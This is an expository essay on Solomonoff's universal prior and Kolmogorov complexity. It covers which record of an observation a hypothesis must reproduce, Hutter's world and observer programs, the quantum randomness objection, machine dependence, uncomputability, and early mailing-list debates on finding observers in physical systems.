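# Simplicity priors and the observations a hypothesis must match

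## Hypotheses as programs, and five records of one second

A simplicity prior is a rule that assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, with simpler hypotheses getting more. In the best-known version, which goes back to a 1964 proposal by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, every hypothesis is a computer program, and simpler hypotheses are shorter programs. Evidence rules out any program that fails to print what someone has observed. The method belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of programs. It represents observations as strings of 0s and 1s, but it doesn't specify how to turn a person's situation into such a string, and there is more than one way to do so.

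Suppose a person looks at a red wall for one second. To apply the method to that second, someone must first write it down, and they could write at least five different records.

One record is the person's own report, "I see a red wall". That is sixteen characters, or 128 bits at eight bits a character. It includes the colour and the object but omits the shade, the lighting, the crack near the floor and anything else the person perceived without mentioning.

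Another record is the train of impulses that runs down the optic nerves during the second. It is part of the sensory record, the sequence of signals that the sense organs deliver. A character in Arbital's teaching dialogue *Solomonoff induction* remembers hearing that the retina sends out about 100 megabits per second, which further processing very quickly cuts to 1 megabit. These figures are hearsay, but they give a sense of how large the record is. The impulses include detail that the person never notices but, as Leuenberger (2021) points out in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, leave out the person's memories and thoughts. The person also never has the impulses in raw form, because the brain processes them heavily before conscious reasoning starts.

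A much thinner record comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), he argues that an agent might respond best to its senses if its beliefs ranged over an extra, "imaginary" dimension of possibility. Each kind of stimulation makes the agent certain of one matching proposition in that dimension. The proposition is like an internal label, such as "signal number 4,071". It only distinguishes this signal from every other signal the agent could have received, and contains no reference to the wall or the colour red.

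Another possible record is the person's conscious experience, what it is like to stand there looking. Leuenberger thinks the right record is this entire experience and nothing more. It includes passing thoughts and memories (the wall may remind the person of a school corridor) and excludes any impulses that made no difference to how things looked. The experience is hard to write down, so Leuenberger includes only the aspects that someone could describe in principle, such as the network of similarities among colours, in which red is closer to orange than to green. This leaves out the redness of red and keeps the experience structure, the part of the experience that consists of relations.

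Last, one could record the whole state of the brain at the end of the second, including every stored memory and every process that runs without the person's awareness. *Law without law* (2017) starts from observer states of this general kind and works towards physics. Treating such a state as a string requires assuming that a classical, potentially finite description is enough to capture an agent, an assumption *Algorithmic Idealism* makes explicitly. The observer state contains far more than the person could report, but it leaves out everything outside the brain.

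A model that gets one of these records right can get another wrong. A program that prints the sixteen characters of the report doesn't need to contain an eye or a wall, and might only store the sentence. Reports also differ from experiences when people misjudge what they see. In *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Schwarz gives the example of 14 pens on his desk. He might think there are 15, although his visual experience plausibly settles the number at 14. A model of his experience would then have to include fourteen pens, even though a model of what he says would have to print "fifteen".

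Or suppose the person only dreams of the red wall, so vividly that the dream matches the waking second. A model containing the dreamer reproduces the experience but not the optic nerve signals, because the dreamer's optic nerves carry quite different impulses. Conversely, the same impulses could reach two brains with different memories, so a model can print the signals perfectly and still get the brain wrong. The word "experience" hides some of these differences. In the blog post *Imaginary Foundations*, which has the same title as his paper, Schwarz allows for sorting experiences either by what they are like or by physical features such as the excitation of receptor cells.

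### Programs and their lengths

A bit string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Text, sound and pictures can all be encoded this way, so the restriction to bit strings excludes little. The Arbital dialogue uses a webcam with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits per pixel and 60 frames per second, which produces about 4 gigabits per second. From here on, "the observation" means the string a hypothesis has to reproduce.

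A hypothesis is a program for a universal machine. Universal machines come from the work of Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each Turing machine does one job, but some, called universal machines, have the job of imitating any other Turing machine from a coded description. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare this to an ordinary computer running software, where the program describes a machine for one task in code and the computer simulates that machine. The notation U(p) = x means that the universal machine U runs the program p, prints x and halts.

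The complexity of x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Point the webcam at a perfectly even red wall. The footage is one 32-bit colour value repeated 124,416,000 times, so a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print all 4 gigabits. A real camera adds noise, and noise has no short description, so the program has to carry it along more or less bit by bit. There is a general bound for such mixed cases in Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. For any computable probability distribution P, and up to a constant,

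K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x)

The total description length is the bits needed to state the law plus the bits needed to encode the data, which increase as the data become less probable under the law. K depends on the choice of U, and no algorithm computes it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists these as the well-known problems of the approach.

Each program p gets the weight 2^(−length(p)), which is the chance of writing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program has half that. But there are 2^n strings of length n, so together they have weight 1. Since this holds for every n, the total over all lengths is infinite, whereas probabilities must sum to 1.

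The fix is to make programs self-delimiting. U reads its input tape from left to right and never backs up, and Hutter defines a program as the stretch of tape that U has read by the time it halts. So no program can be the beginning of a longer one. If U halts after reading 0110, it halts at that point on every tape that starts with 0110 and never reads a fifth bit.

If an endless tape is filled with coin flips, at most one program can appear at its start. The events "the tape begins with p" and "the tape begins with q" are therefore mutually exclusive for any two different programs p and q, so the probabilities of all such events add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. For example, if the only programs are 0, 10 and 110, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 is the probability that the tape starts with 111, in which case the machine never halts.

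### Two forms of the universal prior

The universal prior of x is the probability that U outputs x when its tape holds coin flips. "Outputs x" can mean two things, and Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, give a formula for each. If the machine has to print exactly x and halt, the formula is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all p with U(p) = x

If the output only has to begin with x, and may then run on for ever, it is

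M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that p no longer produces x if its last bit is removed. Without that condition, the same program would count many times, each time with different idle bits added to the end. M also needs a slightly different machine, called a monotone machine, which turns a stream of input bits into output bits as it reads them.

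For a single moment m is the natural choice. The record of the red-wall second is complete, and a program that prints it and halts has done the whole job. For prediction one wants M, because the record is still growing and nobody can tell whether more output is on the way. The predicted chance that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight behind x that lies on programs which continue with a 1. (The shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, since some programs print x and then nothing more.)

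The two forms can give very different numbers. Suppose the record has a 1 for each second the wall stays red, giving a run of n ones. A short program that prints ones forever counts towards M however large n is, so M never falls below that program's weight. To count towards m, a program must also stop after n ones, so it must encode n in some form. A million is easy to specify, but a typical number of around that size takes about twenty bits, which makes m correspondingly lower.

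M(x) gives more weight to short programs, and Rathmanner and Hutter show that one can get this result without assuming a preference for simplicity. Take all strings of some fixed length, say ten bits, and give each of the 1,024 the same probability. Suppose a three-bit program makes the machine print x whatever bits follow. The other seven bits can be filled in 128 ways, so the program accounts for 128 of the 1,024 strings, or one eighth, which is 2^(−3). Its weight is the share of strings that begin with it, and letting the fixed length grow brings in programs of every size.

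Since m(x) sums over infinitely many programs, it would be hopeless to reason about if the long ones mattered much. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, shows that they don't:

−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1)

Here O(1) stands for an amount that stays within a fixed bound whatever x is, so m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Clearly m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program is itself a term in the sum. A proof of the other direction must rule out the possibility that x has no short program but so many long ones that their weights add up to something large.

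If many long programs together give x a large weight, we can use them to build a short code for x. We run all programs side by side and keep a running total of the weight behind each output. When the total for x passes 1/1024, we reserve an 11-bit codeword for x; when it passes 1/512, we reserve a 10-bit one, and so on for each doubling. The codewords for x together weigh no more than m(x), so there is room for every string's codewords, and one fixed decoding program turns any codeword back into its string. So x has a program of roughly −log₂ m(x) bits, plus the length of the decoder.

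Leuenberger relies on this theorem to weigh two hypotheses by the length of the shortest program for each. If the lengths differ by 20 bits, the hypothesis with the shorter program is 2^20 times likelier, or about a million. But the theorem is about the total weight behind a string, and Leuenberger does not spell out the further step needed to apply it to two families of programs that print the same string. For M, the length of the shortest program matches the total weight less closely. By the formula in Hutter and colleagues, −log₂ M(x) can fall short of K(x) by a term on the order of the logarithm of x's length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that even the version of complexity designed for monotone machines does not match M to within a constant.

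### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov, Levin and the razor

*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) places Solomonoff's 1964 paper in the context of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a decades-long effort to find a rule for calculating the probability of a prediction from data. Solomonoff's rule used programs, and his presentation was not fully rigorous. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 independently arrived at the length of the shortest program as a measure of information. Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made Solomonoff's idea mathematically exact at the start of the 1970s.

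People usually take Ockham's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity, to mean that one should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The universal prior measures simplicity by program length and halves a program's weight for each additional bit. Unlike the razor, it also keeps all the longer programs that fit the data, with smaller weights. Hutter and colleagues credit this idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the data.

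Researchers disagree about whether the mathematics also justifies the razor. Rathmanner and Hutter think it does, because the preference for short programs follows from the padding argument without being assumed. Sterkenburg is sceptical. Filling the tape from many distributions other than fair coin flips gives the same family of priors, and then a program's length no longer determines its weight. He argues that the prior guarantees good predictions because it reserves some share for every computable alternative, and it is not clear what simplicity adds to that. His objection does not undermine the definition, but it weakens the claim that indifference alone leads to the razor.

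Both sides start from x, but no formula for K, m or M specifies whether x should be sixteen characters of speech, a hundred megabits of nerve impulses or a brain. Hutter lists the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), which holds up to a constant for any computable function f. If some short procedure f computes the report from the brain state, then a short program for the brain state gives a program for the report that is only slightly longer. A short program for the report doesn't generally give a short program for the brain state. The shortest program for "I see a red wall" may well store the sentence and contain no person, whereas the shortest program for a richer record may generate a universe and find the person there. Which string, then, must a hypothesis reproduce to match what the person observed, and what does the prior then imply about the wall, other people's minds, and copies or simulations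 of the person looking?

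## How data rule models out

The first steps are the same whichever string counts as the observation. Every program p starts with weight 2^(−length(p)). We run each program and compare its output with the data x, bit by bit. If a bit differs, we discard the program. If the output begins with x, we keep the program at its old weight. The surviving weights add up to M(x), so we divide each by M(x) to turn them back into probabilities. The chance that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), as before.

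Suppose the data are 01010101 and exactly three programs match them, with lengths of 10, 14 and 16 bits. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs match the data, and nobody knows all their lengths.

| What the program prints | Length | Relative weight | Share after 8 bits | Ninth bit | Share if the ninth bit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
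| 01 for ever | 10 bits | 64 | 93% | 0 | 98% |
| 01 four times, then only 1s | 14 bits | 4 | 6% | 1 | none |
| 01 ten times, then only 0s | 16 bits | 1 | 1% | 0 | 2% |

The predicted chance of a 0 is 65/69, or about 94%. A 0 would rule out the second program, and the other two would share its 6%. A 1 would rule out the first and third programs, raising the second program's probability from about 6% to 100%.

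A short program is still ruled out if its output doesn't match the data. A 6-bit program that prints only 0s would have started with sixteen times the weight of the program that ended up with the most weight, but it would have been ruled out at the second bit of the data.

The data also don't change the odds between the surviving programs, which are 64:4:1 both before the first bit arrives and after the eighth. So if two programs print the same string for ever but compute different things along the way (one simulates a whole street, the other only what a single camera sees of it), the odds between them depend only on their lengths, however much data arrives.

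### Hypotheses that allow for noise

A program that prints a perfectly even red fails at the first noisy pixel in real webcam footage of a red wall, even if it describes the wall correctly. This seems too harsh, and a second form of the method avoids the problem.

In the second form a hypothesis ν doesn't print one string. It assigns a probability ν(x) to every string x. Its prior weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes these probabilities, and the prior as a whole is a weighted average:

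ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν

Once x has been observed, each hypothesis's share is its prior weight times ν(x), divided by ξ(x). This is Bayes' theorem, and ν(x) is the likelihood. Noise can lower a hypothesis's share but can't reduce it to zero unless the hypothesis assigned zero probability to x.

Suppose a record of 20 bits contains 18 ones. A fair coin takes 10 bits to describe as a hypothesis, while a coin that lands on one 90% of the time takes 16, because the description has to include the bias. The 6 extra bits make the biased coin 64 times less probable before the record is considered. But the record is about 1,574 times more probable under the biased coin, which makes that hypothesis roughly 25 times more probable than the fair coin overall. The two zeros in the record rule out the hypothesis "always one", however short its description.

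The two forms agree up to a constant factor, even though the programs in the first form are deterministic, because the universal machine has an endless tape of coin flips. For any hypothesis ν, some program first describes ν and then uses the rest of the tape as random bits to draw an output from ν. The tape begins with this description with probability 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant factor, and the output then begins with x with probability ν(x). So M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

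For the other direction, M is one of the hypotheses in the average, so ξ(x) is always at least a fixed fraction of M(x). This requires the average to include hypotheses whose probabilities can only be approximated from below and may add up to less than one. For this class, Sterkenburg presents the stronger theorem that feeding coin flips to the universal machines yields exactly the same set of priors as averaging over the class with computable weights.

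In the first form, noise eliminates the tapes whose random bits lead to the wrong pixels. This is harmless because plenty of tapes that begin with the right law remain.

### Charging a theory for its mistakes

Most scientific theories are silent about some of the data and slightly wrong about the rest. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, deals with this by adding a table of errors. A theory has a program q that generates a universe and a program s that picks the observer's data out of it. The table b lists every bit that q and s get wrong or leave open. Together the three reproduce the data exactly, so the theory passes the filter after all, at a price. Between two theories, Hutter picks the one with the smaller total:

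Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s)

If a theory gets 100 bits wrong in a million-bit record, specifying which bits to correct takes about 1,470 bits. A theory with no errors is therefore preferred if it is less than about 1,470 bits longer. A theory that gets half the bits wrong needs about a million bits of corrections, which is no better than storing the record itself.

If none of the competing theories predicts a certain bit, Hutter leaves it out of the comparison, because it would add the same length to each. For example, a comparison of two astronomical theories can ignore the positions of cars, which neither theory predicts.

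Hutter applies a simplicity prior to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes them more or less directly, while the heliocentric model needs extra code to convert its orbits into what people see from Earth. If both models fit the data perfectly, the heliocentric one would be preferable only if its simpler orbits saved more bits than the conversion code added. But the geocentric model is less accurate, so it also needs a longer error table, and Hutter thinks this clearly makes the heliocentric model the better one.

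For a probabilistic theory P, an encoding of the data x that is |log₂ P(x)| bits long replaces the error table. If L is the total length of the theory and the encoded data, then 2^(−L) is again the prior times the likelihood, so the error table and the weighted average rank theories the same way.

Hutter's example is the binary expansion of π. The theory that these bits are fair coin flips is very short, but each bit of data adds one bit to its total description length. A program that computes π is longer, but the data add nothing to its total. If the program is 150 bits longer, say, the coin-flip theory gives the shorter total only until the data reach 150 bits.

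### The objection from quantum coin flips

According to standard quantum mechanics, some events are truly random, and a long series of them has no short description. Does this refute a prior that favours short descriptions?

The short essay *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that the universal prior might conflict with quantum mechanics even after many observations. An observer flips a quantum coin a million times and the results look fair. By the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, every sequence of 1,000 further flips should be equally likely. But every program that matches the data already contains the bits needed to produce the first million flips. Continuing with 1,000 heads takes only a few more bits, whereas a typical random sequence takes about 1,000 more. So the universal prior makes the run of heads much more probable than any particular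 random-looking sequence.

The essay also gives the usual reply. The Born rule is computable, so the fair-coin hypothesis is in the mixture, and the observer's probabilities can never be lower than the fair-coin probabilities by more than a constant factor. The essay argues that this reply is not enough, because experiments should reveal that factor, yet real quantum coin flips pass every known test of randomness.

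I think the reply is stronger than the essay suggests. Suppose the hypothesis "fair flips for the first million, then only heads" takes 30 more bits to specify than "fair flips", and so has about a billionth of its weight. That is vastly more than the 2^(−1000) the Born rule assigns to a run of 1,000 heads, so the essay's comparison is correct. But there are nearly 2^1000 random-looking sequences, and together they have almost all of the probability. Including this hypothesis moves the predicted chance of heads on the next flip away from one half by less than a billionth.

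The essay also claims that the first hundred or so surviving programs should outweigh all the others combined, however long the record gets. They can do so without favouring heads, because M allows programs that keep reading the tape. One very short program copies its input to its output. After a million random flips, this program followed by those million bits is among the shortest survivors, and the next bit it prints is a fair coin flip. The claim would be a real problem if every program fixed its whole output in advance, because the simplest continuations would then always dominate.

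A theorem in Sterkenburg limits the effect of the constant factor. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits. Someone who always answers "one half" then loses one bit per flip, or a million bits over a million flips. On any sequence, a weighted average of hypotheses loses at most −log₂ w bits more than any hypothesis in it, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. If the fair coin has a weight of 2^(−10), the average loses at most 1,000,010 bits over the million flips. The extra loss relative to the fair coin remains at most ten bits however many flips are collected.

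Describing the flips takes many bits. Hutter accepts that quantum randomness adds a huge number of bits to otherwise elegant theories, but every theory that treats the flips as random needs the same number of extra bits. He also mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that the randomness is only apparent and comes from a small program. If someone found that program, a theory that used it would need far fewer bits, and the prior would strongly favor it. Until then, the fair coin is the best available hypothesis, and a predictor that uses the prior can learn it.

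### How quickly the predictions improve

Solomonoff proved a general version of this. Let μ be the true source of the data, and assume that it is computable. At each step, take the difference between the probability M gives to the next bit and the probability μ gives to it, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless record, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the same bound as k ln √2 + O(1), for a source with a program of k bits.

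The proof starts from the inequality M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), which holds up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however long x is. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term per bit, and each term measures how far M's forecast for that bit is from μ's. By Pinsker's inequality, each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts, so dividing by two gives the bound.

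If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total squared error is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,500, even in an endless record. The bound doesn't limit when they happen, because a source can follow a simple pattern for a billion bits and then change.

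The guarantee also covers the record as a whole, but often only part of a record follows a simple rule. In the string 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others may be anything. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the predictable bits shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable patterns the sum of these errors still grows without limit, though very slowly, while the sum of their squares is finite. The same slow growth can occur when the task is to label a series of inputs and the right label is always 0. So the guarantee for a simple rule inside a messy record is slightly weaker than the one for a simple record. A sensory record could well be mixed in this way, with a few regular features among much irregular detail.

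### The choice of machine

Every length in this section depends on the universal machine U. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes K(x) by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever x is, and people often conclude that the choice of machine is unimportant.

Sterkenburg points out that how much the choice of machine affects a record's complexity depends on which is fixed first. If two machines are fixed and the record grows, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero. But if the record is fixed first, someone can then choose two machines that give it complexities differing by any amount. The same goes for the probabilities of the record.

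Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the differences between universal machines' predictions disappear with enough data. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions from any two universal machines converge with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Uncomputability and Neth's dilemma

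No algorithm can carry out the filtering. Some programs run for a long time without printing the next bit, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. Running more programs for longer approximates M(x) from below, and the estimate never gets worse. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and the estimate of a ratio can go up and down. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can even approximate the predictions from below. The estimates eventually converge, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are.

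Hilary Putnam found in 1963, while criticising Carnap, that for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing. We can build the sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gave at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is.

After n bits with k ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose each bit is chosen to be the one the rule considers less likely, with ties going to 0. The rule's first four probabilities are then 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5, so the first four bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The sequence continues to alternate, which makes it the same data that the 10-bit program at the start of this section prints. Every computable predictor does badly on some sequence built this way.

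The usual response to uncomputability is to approximate the prior by limiting the length and running time of the programs, then raising the limits as more computing power becomes available. Neth argues that this conflicts with the appeal to convergence used to answer the problem of machine choice. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. When two approximations rule out different sequences, nothing guarantees that they will converge, and they may even move towards complete disagreement as both are updated on more of the same data. Keeping the guarantee of convergence therefore means keeping the uncomputable prior, which nobody can use.

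Neth doubts that a physical reasoner could hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to report it, since such a reasoner can presumably represent and act on only computable priors. The dilemma matters less to a philosopher who wants to know what an ideal simplicity prior would imply, because that philosopher can accept that it is uncomputable. But this leaves convergence as the only defence against the arbitrary choice of machine.

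In his March 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg goes further and questions the value of the universal prior even as an ideal. If an uncomputable prior is acceptable, he sees no reason to prefer this one to a plain average over all computable probability distributions, which also learns every computable source. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for others to approach. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable choice of machine and limits, so advice to approximate it amounts to little more than advice to consider many hypotheses.

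Proponents would add that we should weight hypotheses by simplicity. Sterkenburg answers that every predictor favours what is simple under some measure of description length, so this advice gives no guidance until someone defends a particular measure. The convergence bound still holds, but it holds for every machine, so it can't justify choosing one over another.

### Short records

On another machine, the first two of the three programs that print 01010101 might swap lengths. The program "01 four times, then only 1s" would then take 10 bits and have 93% of the weight, so the most probable ninth bit would be 1. The eight observed bits can't prevent this, because both programs fit them perfectly.

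If hypotheses are probabilistic, we can calculate how much data it takes to overcome a machine's bias towards one of them. Suppose a coin lands on one 90% of the time. Each flip then favours the true hypothesis over the fair coin by about half a bit on average, so if the machine favours the fair coin by 100 bits, it takes about 190 flips to overcome that. The machine's bias is fixed while the evidence keeps growing, so the choice of machine stops mattering in a long enough record. The 128-bit report "I see a red wall" would be too short to overcome a bias of this size, but a second of optic nerve signals would be more than long enough.

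A long record only helps choose between hypotheses that disagree about it. If two hypotheses reproduce the record exactly, their odds depend only on their lengths, which can change with the choice of machine. Switching to a machine with a 100-bit interpreter could reverse a 20-bit advantage in length. Someone who takes the observation to be a single moment can't wait for more data, because the record of that moment is already complete. They have to defend a particular machine or show that one hypothesis is so much shorter that no reasonable change of machine would matter.

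## Finding the observation inside a modelled world

Write the whole numbers in binary, one after another, as a single endless string:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 … = 11011100101110111…

Mathematicians call the decimal version Champernowne's number. It contains every finite string, including the webcam footage of the red wall, the impulses in the optic nerves during that second and, if a finite string can hold one, a full record of the physical universe. A very short program prints the whole number. If a hypothesis only had to contain the data, a simplicity prior would favour this program over every theory in physics, whatever anyone observed. But the number also contains the footage followed by the wall turning green, and by every other possible continuation, so it doesn't predict what comes next.

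A filter that keeps only programs whose output begins with the data rejects the counting program, but it also rejects a program that simulates the universe from the big bang onwards. The simulation's output doesn't begin with what one person sees in front of a wall nearly 14 billion years later. Both programs produce the data somewhere deep in their output, so the method needs a rule that admits the simulation and rejects the counting program.

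Hutter proposes to charge each theory for the work of digging the data out.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

A complete hypothesis, for Hutter, is the pair of programs q and s that came up earlier with the error tables. The world program q runs on the universal machine U and generates a universe, coded as a string u. He suggests imagining u as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film of everything that ever happens. The extraction program s then runs on the same machine, with u available as an extra input, and prints the observation o:

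U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

Everything about the observer's location, orientation and powers of perception goes into s. Hutter uses a video camera as the observer, either fixed to the ground or mounted on a robot, to avoid arguments about human observers. For a camera in front of the red wall, s has to locate the right place and time in u, calculate what light reaches the lens, and convert that light into pixel values. Electrons and quasars enter the observations only through instruments, whose dials the camera films.

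Hutter considers the pairs whose output agrees with every bit observed so far, and picks the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s)

He predicts by letting the chosen pair keep running. Any pair can be combined into one program that runs q and then applies s to the result, so his method still favours short programs that print the data.

The rule also covers hypotheses that don't really model a world. An extraction program s can ignore u and print a stored copy of the observation, but s is then about as long as the observation. A hypothesis based on physics is preferred only if its total description is shorter than this.

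For Champernowne's string, q is very short, but s must specify where the observation is. The number 180 is 10110100 in binary, and it is the 180th number on the list, so its address is also 10110100. In the same way, any string that starts with 1 can serve as its own address, and a string that starts with 0 needs only a 1 in front. Some strings also appear earlier, across the join between two numbers, but this rarely makes the address much shorter. There are 2^n strings of length n and fewer than 2^k addresses shorter than k bits, so nearly all of the strings need an address nearly as long as themselves. To locate our universe in the list, s would have to contain a complete copy of our universe.

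### The price of finding one person

Finding an observer in an ordinary physical universe is far cheaper. Hutter starts with the Sun. The world program supplies the creation date of every star, so s can sort the stars by age and give the Sun's number in the queue. With 10^11 galaxies, 10^11 stars in each, and a factor of 3 for earlier generations that have burnt out, there are about 3 × 10^22 stars to choose from:

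log₂(3 × 10^22) ≈ 75 bits

Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one human from 7 billion takes 33. Specifying the full location takes 111 bits, fewer than the 128 it takes to write "I see a red wall".

Hutter also makes a rough guess at the length of q. He thinks the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fit into about ten pages of computer code, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest program might be a tenth of that, or 2,000 bytes (16,000 bits). Saying where the observer is would then add less than 1% to the length of the theory.

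The address of a second of noisy webcam footage in Champernowne's string is about as long as the footage itself, at 4 gigabits. If the footage has a short description, s can use that instead, but then the counting program is unnecessary. The spoken report's address, however, is only 128 bits, much shorter than 16,000 bits of physics, so including a universe doesn't shorten a hypothesis that only has to match the sentence. A world program makes a hypothesis shorter only when the required record is long and has regularities that the world explains.

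The figure of 111 bits leaves out the code for recognising a star, and then a planet and a human being, in a raw file of physical events. A program needs that code to use a number in a queue of stars, but Hutter doesn't estimate its length. His alternative is to give the observer's coordinates in space and time, which he says takes more bits but still very few. We can estimate the number. The visible universe has room for about 2.5 × 10^83 boxes the size of a brain, so choosing one takes 277 bits, and choosing a tenth of a second out of 13.8 billion years takes another 62. That makes about 340 bits, and the program doesn't have to recognise a star. But it still has to turn the atoms in the chosen box into an observation.

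### Bits that move between the two programs

Hutter's comparison of Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy shows how the two lengths trade off. The Sun-centred model has a shorter q, because its orbits are simpler, but a longer s, which must convert those orbits into the view from Earth. The Earth-centred model also encodes the astronomer's viewpoint, but does so in q, within its laws of planetary motion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth-centred pair needs 900 bits for q and 50 for s, and the Sun-centred pair needs 600 and 150. If both fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred pair is preferred because it is 200 bits shorter.

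Hutter describes the history of cosmology as a series of such transfers. A small child puts itself at the origin of the world, so its model needs no bits to specify its location. Once it accepts that it is one person among billions, the model needs 33 bits to specify which person it is. But the laws no longer mention the child, which saves more than 33 bits compared with a physics in which everything moves relative to it.

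The transfer from q to s can be complete. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a short program that runs every possible program, a little of each in turn. It therefore generates every computable universe, including ours if ours is computable. But to find ours, s must specify which program generates it, so s has to contain the q that physicists were looking for. The total is only a constant number of bits longer than the ordinary theory. String theory is a less extreme case. Its basic equations are elegant, but a full description must also specify how the extra dimensions are curled up. Hutter guesses that the result is about as long as the standard model with its twenty or so measured constants.

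So the total length is fairly robust, but the dividing line between q and s is not. Hutter concludes that there is no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse. This should trouble anyone who hopes to learn from the prior how much exists. A pair with one universe in it and a pair with all of them can output the same observations forever and have almost the same total length, so we can't use data to decide between them.

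### Minds in crystals and couches

Members of an internet mailing list had arrived at much the same rule about a decade before Hutter, while arguing about when a physical system counts as running a particular computation, such as the one a brain performs. The computer engineer Wei Dai complained that nobody had a formal definition of this, so he leaned towards tying consciousness to information rather than computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, quotes this and replies that information has the same problem, since nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either.

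The difficulty is that patterns are too easy to find. The atoms in a crystal vibrate in so many ways that someone who is free to choose which vibrations to attend to can match any pattern at all, including the brain activity of a man eating ice cream to Beethoven's Fifth. The example comes from Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, who warned that an over-eager search for observers will turn them up in random noise. Counting causes the same trouble. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, reports that several people had noticed that a trivial counting program eventually creates every pattern, minds included. (Hutter, introducing his version in 2010, remarked that he hadn't seen such theories discussed before.)

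As early as June 1998, Dai, in *possibilities for I and Q*, had suggested taking the strings that represent "observer-instants" and weighting them by the universal prior. In the form that Finney later set out, a program of n bits creates a universe, and an interpretation program of m bits takes that universe as input and prints a specification of one observer-moment, a stretch of someone's consciousness too short to contain a noticeable change. The pair contributes

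2^(−(n + m))

to the weight of that observer-moment. In the crystal's case the interpretation program has to bring the entire specification with it, because the vibrations have no real relation to the ice cream or the symphony. That makes m enormous and the contribution negligible. The same goes for the counting program. Instead of a yes or no about whether the crystal contains a mind, Dai's rule gives a number, and for crystals the number is close to zero.

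Finney estimated that for a universe like ours the interpretation program could be under 1,000 bits, while the observer-moment would take at least gigabytes. The 1,000-bit figure looks too low, because if coordinates take about 340 bits, only 660 bits, or about 80 characters of text, are left to specify what a neuron is and which microscopic changes count as its firing. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so even an interpretation program of a million bits would be thousands of times shorter than a stored copy of the observer-moment.

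*UDASSA*, a wiki page named after the theory that grew out of Dai's proposal, describes a harder case. Some forms of encryption let a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Suppose someone runs a simulation of a brain in this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer seems only to turn one meaningless string into another. The extraction program can still recover the brain if it gives the locations of both the computer and the key. If someone destroys the key, the program can fetch it from an earlier moment in u. A brick wall is different because no key to it ever existed. By the coordinate count above, the key's location might add another few hundred bits. It might even be unnecessary, because a short program could try every key until something like a working brain came out, and a longer running time does not add to a program's length.

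*Computability of consciousness*, another message from these debates, objects that the result depends on the choice of machine. Its writer imagines a "measuring engine" rigged so that his couch maps very simply onto Einstein's brain. The constant by which program lengths differ between machines can hide a trick like this. A partial answer is that an interpreter between an ordinary machine and the rigged one would have to contain the description of Einstein's brain, so it would be huge. Anyone who allows only machines with short interpreters between them rules out the couch, but then has to defend that restriction.

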